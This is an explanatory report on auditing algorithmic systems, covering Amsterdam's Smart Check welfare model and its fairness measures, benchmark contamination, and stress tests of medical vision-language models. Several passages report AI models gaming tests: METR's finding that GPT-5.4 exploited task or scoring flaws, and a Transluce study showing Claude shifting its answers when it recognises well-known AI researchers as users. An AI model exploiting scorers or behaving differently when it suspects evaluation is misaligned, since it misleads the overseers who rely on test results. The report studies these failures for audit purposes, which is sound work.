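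Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, which also changes the model's measured performance. If the model raises a false alarm at hour 49 and the system then mutes the patient's alerts for eight hours, nobody sees a useful alert at hour 55. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the average AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Testing the model without the muting rule therefore doesn't measure how well the alerts work in a hospital that mutes them.

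### Inflated scores in language models

Developers of language models report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Here too, a model can get credit for an answer it didn't have to work out. One cause is contamination, where the test questions, their answers or close variants were in the training data, or the model could find them online during the test. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 100 of which were in the training data. If a model gets all of those right and half of the others, it scores 60%, although it can solve only 50% of questions it hasn't seen.

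An auditor with the training data can search it for the test questions, though exact matching will miss paraphrases and translations. Without the data, the auditor can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the score drops. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and suggests checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it.

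The scorer can also be wrong. In a programming task, for example, the model may find the correct solution in the project's version history, or in an answer file that the test's designers forgot to remove. An automatic scorer that checks only the final result will count this as a success. Other tasks are impossible to solve, perhaps because a file is missing, which makes the score too low.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring in some of its successful runs. When METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

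The lower figure, 6 hours, is the better estimate of what the model can do without cheating. It may still be too high, because the reviewers could have missed some of the cheating, or too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had not been there. Repairing the tasks and running them again would help resolve this. Until then, a reader needs both figures and a list of the disqualified runs with the reason for each.

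## Bias controls: Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data, and in tests the gap almost disappeared. But when the city tried it on live applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often instead. The city stopped the project that November. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

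Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an audit of the model in June 2025. Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once, whereas Rotterdam had resisted releasing its model for a year. Privacy law barred the city of Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

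### Fifteen inputs

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

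The model was an explainable boosting machine. For each input, this kind of model learns a curve that assigns points to every possible value. It adds up the points and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone with the curves can look up how many points a third registered address adds, which was impossible with Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) found that explainable boosting machines predicted long-term unemployment in Switzerland nearly as well as the best opaque models.

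Smart Check's 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They also dropped age and cut the number of inputs after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. An auditor cannot tell from the curves alone whether the model is biased, because they don't show which applicants have many addresses or few assets. The auditor also needs the scores of real people whose nationality and gender are known.

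The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it divided the number of wrongly flagged people in each group by the size of the whole group. This false-positive share differs from the false-positive rate, which divides the same number by only those people in the group whose applications were in order. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

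| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Investigation-worthy, as a share of the group | 47% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 56% | 41% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The false-positive rate, which counts only applicants who had done nothing wrong, was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. But precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags on them were mistaken.

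The city reasonably rejected comparisons of precision as too focused on the model's efficiency, but its own measure, the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, can hide severe treatment of a small number of innocent people. Suppose 10 of 100 people in one group have correct applications and the model flags all 10. In another group, 90 of 100 have correct applications and the model flags 10 of them. The false-positive share is 10% in both groups, but an innocent person is certain to face an investigation in the first group and has an 11% chance of one in the second.

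The measure is, however, easier to calculate than the false-positive rate. Staff need to recheck only the flagged applications and know the size of each group. For the false-positive rate, they also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were correct.

Dutch law did not determine which fairness measure the city should use. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) argue in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that general principles such as due care are too open to settle that choice for an agency. A good result on any measure also does not prove that a system is lawful. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that the legal test also covers whether a difference in treatment has a legitimate aim and whether the means are suitable and necessary.

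### Why the measures conflict

A developer might hope to make all the rates equal. An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows why this generally cannot be done. If p is the share of a group that is really positive (its base rate), then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

The formula can be derived by counting people. Of N people, pN are positive, and the model correctly flags pN × (1 − false-negative rate) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − precision)/precision gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who are negative gives the false-positive rate.

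In a hypothetical example, the model assesses 1,000 people from each of Amsterdam's two groups, which have base rates of 47% and 60%. It misses 60% of the positive cases in each group, and two-thirds of its flags are correct in each.

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 470 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 188 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 94 | 120 |
| Applications in order | 530 | 400 |
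| False-positive rate | 18% | 30% |

The false-positive rates differ between the two groups even though precision and the false-negative rate are the same. The city's measure also differs, at 9.4% and 12%. If the base rates differ and the model finds some positive cases, the groups can have equal precision, false-negative rates and false-positive rates only if the model produces no false positives, as would be true of a perfect model. The same constraint applies to caseworkers' decisions.

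The identity rules out equality on all three measures, but a poor model can often improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it describes a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The conflict did arise in Amsterdam. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch citizens, so removing wrongful flags from the non-Dutch group would tend to widen the gap in precision. That gap grew substantially after the city's correction.

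The base rates in the calculation also come from human judgements. If reviewers were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is due to bias, and the true false-positive rate for these applicants was higher than 43.9%.

### Data, objective or threshold

One way developers can try to reduce bias is to change the training data. They can collect more records of a small group, correct labels, remove inputs or make some records count for more than others. Amsterdam removed inputs and changed how much each record counted.

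They can also change the training objective by adding a penalty for unequal treatment:

average loss + λ × gap between the groups

The number λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for a smaller gap. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a loss of 0.52 and a gap of 0.02. Training selects the first if λ is below 0.25 and the second if it is above. An auditor would ask for the value of λ, the reasons for choosing it and exactly how the formula defines the gap.

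The last option is to leave the model alone and use a different decision threshold for each group. Amsterdam could have raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants until their false-positive share fell to 13.7%. But staff would have needed to know each applicant's nationality to apply it, and would have treated people with the same score differently. Weerts notes that, with a few exceptions, protected traits may not be an explicit factor in decisions covered by Dutch equal-treatment law, so a separate threshold for non-Dutch applicants would probably have been illegal. Changing the data avoids this particular problem because the developers use nationality in training, but the finished model never receives it.

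The city had some warning that methods for making algorithms fairer can disappoint. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, by the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study comparing several of these methods, which a researcher named Goedhart completed at the city in October 2020. She concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises". How much they reduced predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

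### Reweighting the past investigations

The standard formula for reweighting, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, gives each record a weight that depends on its group a and its label y:

w(a,y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a,y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the training data contain two groups of 500 people, with 200 positive cases in group A and 100 in group B. Half of all records belong to A and 30% are positive, so positive cases from A would make up 15% of the data if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so their weight is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

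| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| A, negative | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |
| B, positive | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| B, negative | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |

Training multiplies each record's loss by its weight, so a positive case from group B counts twice as much as one from group A. In the weighted data, 30% of each group is positive, so inputs that only distinguish A from B do less to reduce the loss.

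Amsterdam's weights ran in the same direction. The developers gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the reverse for applicants whose papers were in order. The formula would produce this pattern if non-Western applicants had the higher base rate. Many other weights would also fit this pattern, so it does not establish that the city used this version. An auditor could check by calculating the four weights from the training data and comparing them with those in the code. With two groups of equal size and the base rates of 47% and 60%, the formula gives weights between 0.88 and 1.16. If the code contained weights of 0.5 or 2, the developers would have applied a much stronger correction.

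The standard reweighting formula removes the link between group and label in the training data, but it isn't designed to equalize false-positive shares. Developers who use it therefore have to test whether their own measure of fairness improves. If they adjust the weights until it does, they need to repeat the test on new data.

Reweighting reduced the model's bias in Amsterdam's tests. In May 2022, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false-positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

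The correction covered only nationality. The first version was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and men fared no better after the correction. The gap in false-positive rates widened for full-time parents. After publication, the city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that reweighting could also leave bias against combinations of traits in place. For example, a model could wrongly flag 20% of migrants and 20% of other applicants, but flag 30% of women and 10% of men among migrants, with the opposite pattern among everyone else. Separate checks by migrant status and by gender would both find no difference.

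### The live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the pilot, and this time flagged applicants faced investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry, gives April to July.

The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also flagged more people than the old process had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

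Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. The city had set it at 0.56, though more than half of the model's training cases were positive. If half the training cases but only 7% of live applications were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of about 9%. To flag only people whose probability was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true rate may have been different. An auditor could have predicted the excess flags before the pilot from just the percentages of positive cases in the training data and in live applications.

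The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights reduced the influence of circumstances associated with non-Western nationality in the old investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because they looked suspicious, and the differences between groups may have been smaller among ordinary applicants. If so, a correction based on the old cases would have been too strong for the new ones.

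The people checking the flags may also have influenced the result. The city had found that its caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. If staff in the pilot were more willing to clear those applicants after a flag, more of the flags on them would have counted as wrongful. Relabelling a sample of the files with names, gender and nationality hidden would help distinguish between these explanations.

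### Which gaps could be chance

Whether a gap in percentages could be chance depends on how many people were in each group. For two groups of equal size with rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each before the gap exceeds the usual 95% margin is about

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The table's rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants are the published ones. The other rows are based on the assumptions that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the better-treated group and that "almost twice" means 1.9 times.

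| Gap in the false-positive share | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Non-Western almost twice Western, first version | 70 |
| Non-Dutch 1.3 times Dutch, first version | 640 |
| Women 1.22 times men, pilot | 980 |
| Men 1.14 times women, first version | 2,300 |

The large gap between Western and non-Western applicants is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. The same is true of the difference between false-positive rates of 25.9% and 43.9%, since about 50 correct applications in each group would be enough to make chance unlikely. The 14% gap between men and women could easily be due to chance. If the city had tested the first version on a fifth of its 3,400 past investigations, or 680 people, the 1.3-fold gap could also be due to chance.

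The pilot's result for women is borderline. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, each group had about 800 people, fewer than the 980 needed. But 800 would be enough if the model wrongly flagged at least 18% of men, which is possible because it flagged too many people overall. The city also supplied results for eight divisions of the applicants. If there were no real bias and the eight comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would exceed the 95% margin. The pilot therefore gives good reason to doubt that the correction worked, but weaker evidence that the model had become biased against women.

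### The decision to stop

The team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias.

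The city went back to screening by caseworkers, but the pilot does not show whether they are fairer than the model. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. The register entry fits the second account better, because it describes staff checking the applications that the model flagged while the others went on to ordinary processing. If that account is right, the comparison is between the pilot and earlier decisions about other people.

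### Checking whether a control worked

An auditor can start by checking that the control actually ran. To do this, the auditor recalculates the weights, trains the model with and without them, and compares the two versions on the same people. Amsterdam's openness made much of this possible, but the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and the overall pattern was the same. Developers can avoid this problem by saving the random seed and the list of test cases.

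The auditor next needs to find out what the developers tuned the control to achieve. In Amsterdam they tuned it for one measure and one characteristic, and an auditor who checked nothing else would have missed the worse result for parents. The auditor should also test other groups, combinations of groups and other measures of fairness, and report how many people each figure is based on.

Only testing the model in use can show whether the effect lasts. The city could have scored applications for several months without showing caseworkers the results, then had reviewers check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of decisions, finds few independent evaluations of deployed public systems. Official descriptions are a poor substitute for them. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September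 2025, lists Smart Check as no longer in use but still says that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

### Conflicting lessons

De Zwart thinks the city did everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but that the project was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. In March 2022, the Participation Council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. These objections don't depend on how well the model performs.

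Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration has systematically led to human-rights violations. Writing in a Dutch public-administration magazine, van Trigt (2026) reports that Amnesty wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and to stop using them until a ban is in place. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit would allow them for welfare only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

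Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, draws nearly the opposite lesson. He points out that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply equally to human caseworkers, and that going back to using caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

Their point about the comparison is strong, though it supports measuring and correcting the caseworkers' bias at least as much as keeping the model. The city seemed to accept the comparison. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), a letter to its audit office six weeks before the pilot ended, it agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and called a ban on algorithms unnecessary.

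The city has since promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, an unfinished draft from 2024, lists the existing safeguards: a second employee checks each decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. It also reports 301 complaints over three years about how staff had treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject. Complaints are unlikely to reveal the kind of bias the Smart Check team measured, because an applicant who is needlessly investigated cannot see how often this happens to others.

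Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to Amsterdam, says the city will not use AI to assess applications again, and that it was perhaps unfortunate to begin with such a complicated system. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could also work better for some groups than for others, but its false alarms would do much less harm if they led only to an unnecessary letter.

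## Stress testing: medical models under changed conditions

Amsterdam's model had already flagged real applicants when the city learned that its bias correction had failed. Auditors use stress tests to find such failures earlier. They run a model under conditions different from those of its standard test, for example on images from a new camera or on a question with its picture missing.

### Equal scores, different models

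Two models trained in the same way on the same data can score the same on the standard test and behave quite differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developers get may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training.

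Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Using made-up values, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks of data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%. Fitting the early data more carefully would not help, because those data can only determine the growth rate, not β and D separately.

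### Subgroups, new data and paired inputs

The simplest stress test splits the ordinary test data into subgroups and compares the results. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Overall accuracy was similar, but accuracy on some skin types varied more between versions. An auditor could have judged one version fair and another biased, although both came from the same training process.

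Because the groups were small, the team shuffled the skin-type labels repeatedly to measure how much variation chance would produce. For skin type IV, with 798 images, only 3% of the shuffles gave as much variation as the real labels. For type II, with 437 images, 29% did. This is fairly weak evidence, because the team checked four skin types and there was about an 11% chance that at least one would give a result as low as 3% by luck.

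An auditor can also test a model on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The same team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The versions had nearly the same AUC on 3,712 standard test images, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Even allowing for the smaller number of images, a difference in variation this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the versions also gave similar probabilities of disease for the familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera. A clinic with that camera could not have used the standard results to choose between the versions.

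The most precise method is to change one thing in an input and compare the two outputs, as the journalists did with the gender field in Rotterdam. D'Amour and colleagues used this method on a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the time of day in patients' records, and in a second test also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Neither change should affect the predictions much if the model relies on the state of the patient's kidneys. But staff take extra samples from patients who need closer monitoring, so a model can learn from signs of the staff's concern, much as the Epic alert learned from antibiotic orders.

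All 15 versions of the kidney model had similar scores on the original records. On the altered records they did worse, and their scores varied more. When the team compared two versions that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

Edited records can be unrealistic, as some were in Rotterdam. Data from a new source avoid this problem but are harder to interpret, because a different camera may also mean a different clinic with different patients, and any of these could explain a drop in accuracy.

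### Medical questions without the picture

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 can answer questions about X-rays and photographs, and they score well on medical benchmarks. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether six of these models needed the images. The questions came from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, and each paired a short case description with one or more images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions and from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions.

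A good doctor could answer some of the questions from the text, so that is not necessarily a fault. The team therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. In a separate test of 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that made a previously wrong option correct. The table leaves out the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly throughout.

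| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 32% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% | 33% | 81% | 48% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62% | 38% | 31% | 77% | 53% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 59% | 34% | 34% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% | 1% | 37% | 42% |

GPT-4o did so badly without images because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. The other models scored well above chance. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. This suggests the original set of options contained clues to the answer.

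The reordering result is less convincing. After the team shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image and eight more right with it. Gu and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the model relied on superficial patterns. They suggest that the gain may be chance, or that the wrong options are less distracting when the model can see the image. But the two changes are almost the same size, so the loss could be chance too.

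Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when given no images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat all the leading models on the held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark evidently measures something other than the ability to read X-rays. Text questions have a similar problem. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models and found that destructive edits to a medical question changed the answer in only a minority of cases.

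Swapping an image shows more than removing it, but a model may change its answer simply because the picture is different. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, controlled for this by swapping each X-ray twice. One replacement came from a patient with the same answer to the question, such as "yes, there is fluid", and the other from a patient with the opposite answer. They then calculated, among the questions a model had first got right,

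share of answers that change with the opposite X-ray − share that change with the same-answer X-ray

A perfect model would score 100 − 0 = 100. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7, so it used the image to some extent. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 15.0 − 13.6 = 1.4, so its answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question and scored 0. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, while the models were right between 50% and 73% of the time.

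Those were all models that anyone can download. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) includes much stronger models. Its test compares images that contain a lesion, the same images with the lesion erased, and images that never had one.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is there | Reports a lesion after erasure | Reports a lesion where there never was one |
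|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 52% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% |
| MedScope-4B | 85% | 10% | 8% |

The leading models are good at finding lesions, but they still report many that have been erased from the image. Some of these reports may be reasonable, because the rest of the image can contain other signs of disease. MedScope-4B, a small model trained on images altered in this way, rarely makes this mistake. It may have learned to examine the right place or to recognize what an erased lesion looks like. An auditor would need to test it on images altered by a different method to find out which.

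### Choosing conditions and a pass mark

An auditor starts with a statement of what the model should do, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contract, and then looks for realistic conditions in which the model might break it. One such condition is a missing image, since uploads can fail. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images they had not attached, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro often named a serious condition, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

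OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which advises the public, should tell people in an emergency to go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (February 2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 cases, each written in 16 variants. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent care by 11.7. For example, that would raise a 10% chance of such a shift to 57%. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

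The 52% failure rate is less reliable than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from 33 failures in 64 answers to variants of just four cases. The prompts also made the system choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot.

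They tested other models to see how much the format mattered. On an asthma emergency they had written themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the four original emergencies, six models did worse in free text, giving advice that was not urgent enough 50% of the time, compared with 17% with the original prompt. All of those inadequate free-text answers told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scorers counted as too late.

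Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not rule out problems with it. The results do show that an auditor should run the same cases in several formats, including the one patients use, and should decide in advance whether "see a doctor today" is adequate advice for someone with severe asthma.

The pass mark also has to match the contract. Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a single robustness score, with one penalty for losing accuracy when the image is missing and another for keeping accuracy on questions that need the image. The first penalty is about 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for GPT-5, partly because GPT-4o declined to guess. An auditor who had first written down that a model should say when an image is missing would have counted this in GPT-4o's favour.

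An auditor who sets the criterion before seeing the results cannot change it to suit them. Before running their most important swap, Lotfinia and colleagues fixed the rule for deciding whether a model used the image. If the plan has to change, the report should give both the planned result and the one that replaced it. In the lesion study, the plan for one version of MedScope was to report the majority vote of three runs. The paper reported the first run instead, explained why and also gave the vote.

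A report of failures should also include how many answers changed, not only the change in accuracy, because a model can lose ten correct answers and gain ten others while its score stays the same. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) counts the diagnoses that change. Reversing the order of the images in an MRI scan changed 22% to 28% of GPT-5.4's diagnoses, depending on the type of scan, and 10% to 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Auditors should also run identical inputs twice, because some answers change from run to run anyway.

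The direction of the errors matters too. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* that OpenEvidence, a system for doctors, erred on the safe side on the same 60 cases used to test ChatGPT Health. Refusals need to be counted separately, because a scorer that accepts only "yes" or "no" would treat sensible refusals as failures. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 questions, mostly because there was "no chest".

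### What a pass does not prove

Suppose a model handles n cases without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model passes all 60 cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. With four cases, the bound rises to 53%, so even a perfect result on the four emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test would have been weak evidence of safety. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

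Even that calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the model will be used on. In a stress test, auditors choose the conditions, and a model can fail under one that nobody thought of. Results on one stress test also do little to predict results on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model that all scored between 83% and 85% on a standard test of reasoning about sentences, then ran a dozen stress tests on them. Versions that did well on one stress test were often no better than average on another.

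*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max, which did equally well at recognising which problem was most urgent. When the researchers added contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases where the other three stayed right. An auditor who tested only urgency would have found no difference between the models.

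A stress-test result applies only to the version tested, since retraining with a new seed can change it. Once a test is public, developers can train for it, which may fix the underlying problem or only improve the model's performance on that test.

### Tests that the model recognises

A test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published evidence that a model's answers can change depending on who is asking. The paper, *User awareness in frontier models* by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, mainly uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can include the user's email address in the model's input.

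The test used 280 invented or borrowed identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude was given the same tasks with every identity, about 100 items per task. It predicted its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, and responded to requests that might be harmful. This is a paired test because only the identity changed. The unknown employees help to separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer.

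The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in its predictions about itself was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was supposedly Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its predictions about itself fell by 5 points, and the share of borderline requests it treated as suspicious fell by 7.3 percentage points.

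These figures probably overstate the effect on tests in general, because Zhong and colleagues kept only the tasks and models that showed an effect in a pilot. In that pilot, tasks with more objective answers tended to show no effect, so a multiple-choice medical test may be less vulnerable than a test of a model's judgement. But the effect occurs in many models. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

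Reading the model's written reasoning would seldom have revealed this, because the model mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials in the main experiment. In the smaller comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, did so in 30% of trials, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%. Auditors can at least avoid testing from accounts that identify them, and can repeat part of the test under several ordinary names.

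Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors also need to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by having people review random samples of real use, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

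Steinhardt is right that sampling real conversations comes too late for a new kind of failure, and it is also poor at finding rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. But stress tests cannot resolve Chiodo's objection, because a model that detects one test may detect the next. Real conversations are most useful as a check on the tests. With users' permission, an auditor could rerun a sample of their requests in the test environment and compare the new answers with the ones the users received. If the two sets differ more than answers from repeated runs of the same request do, the test results do not reliably predict the model's behaviour in use.

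## Code review: civil-war predictions, a hiring company and X's feed

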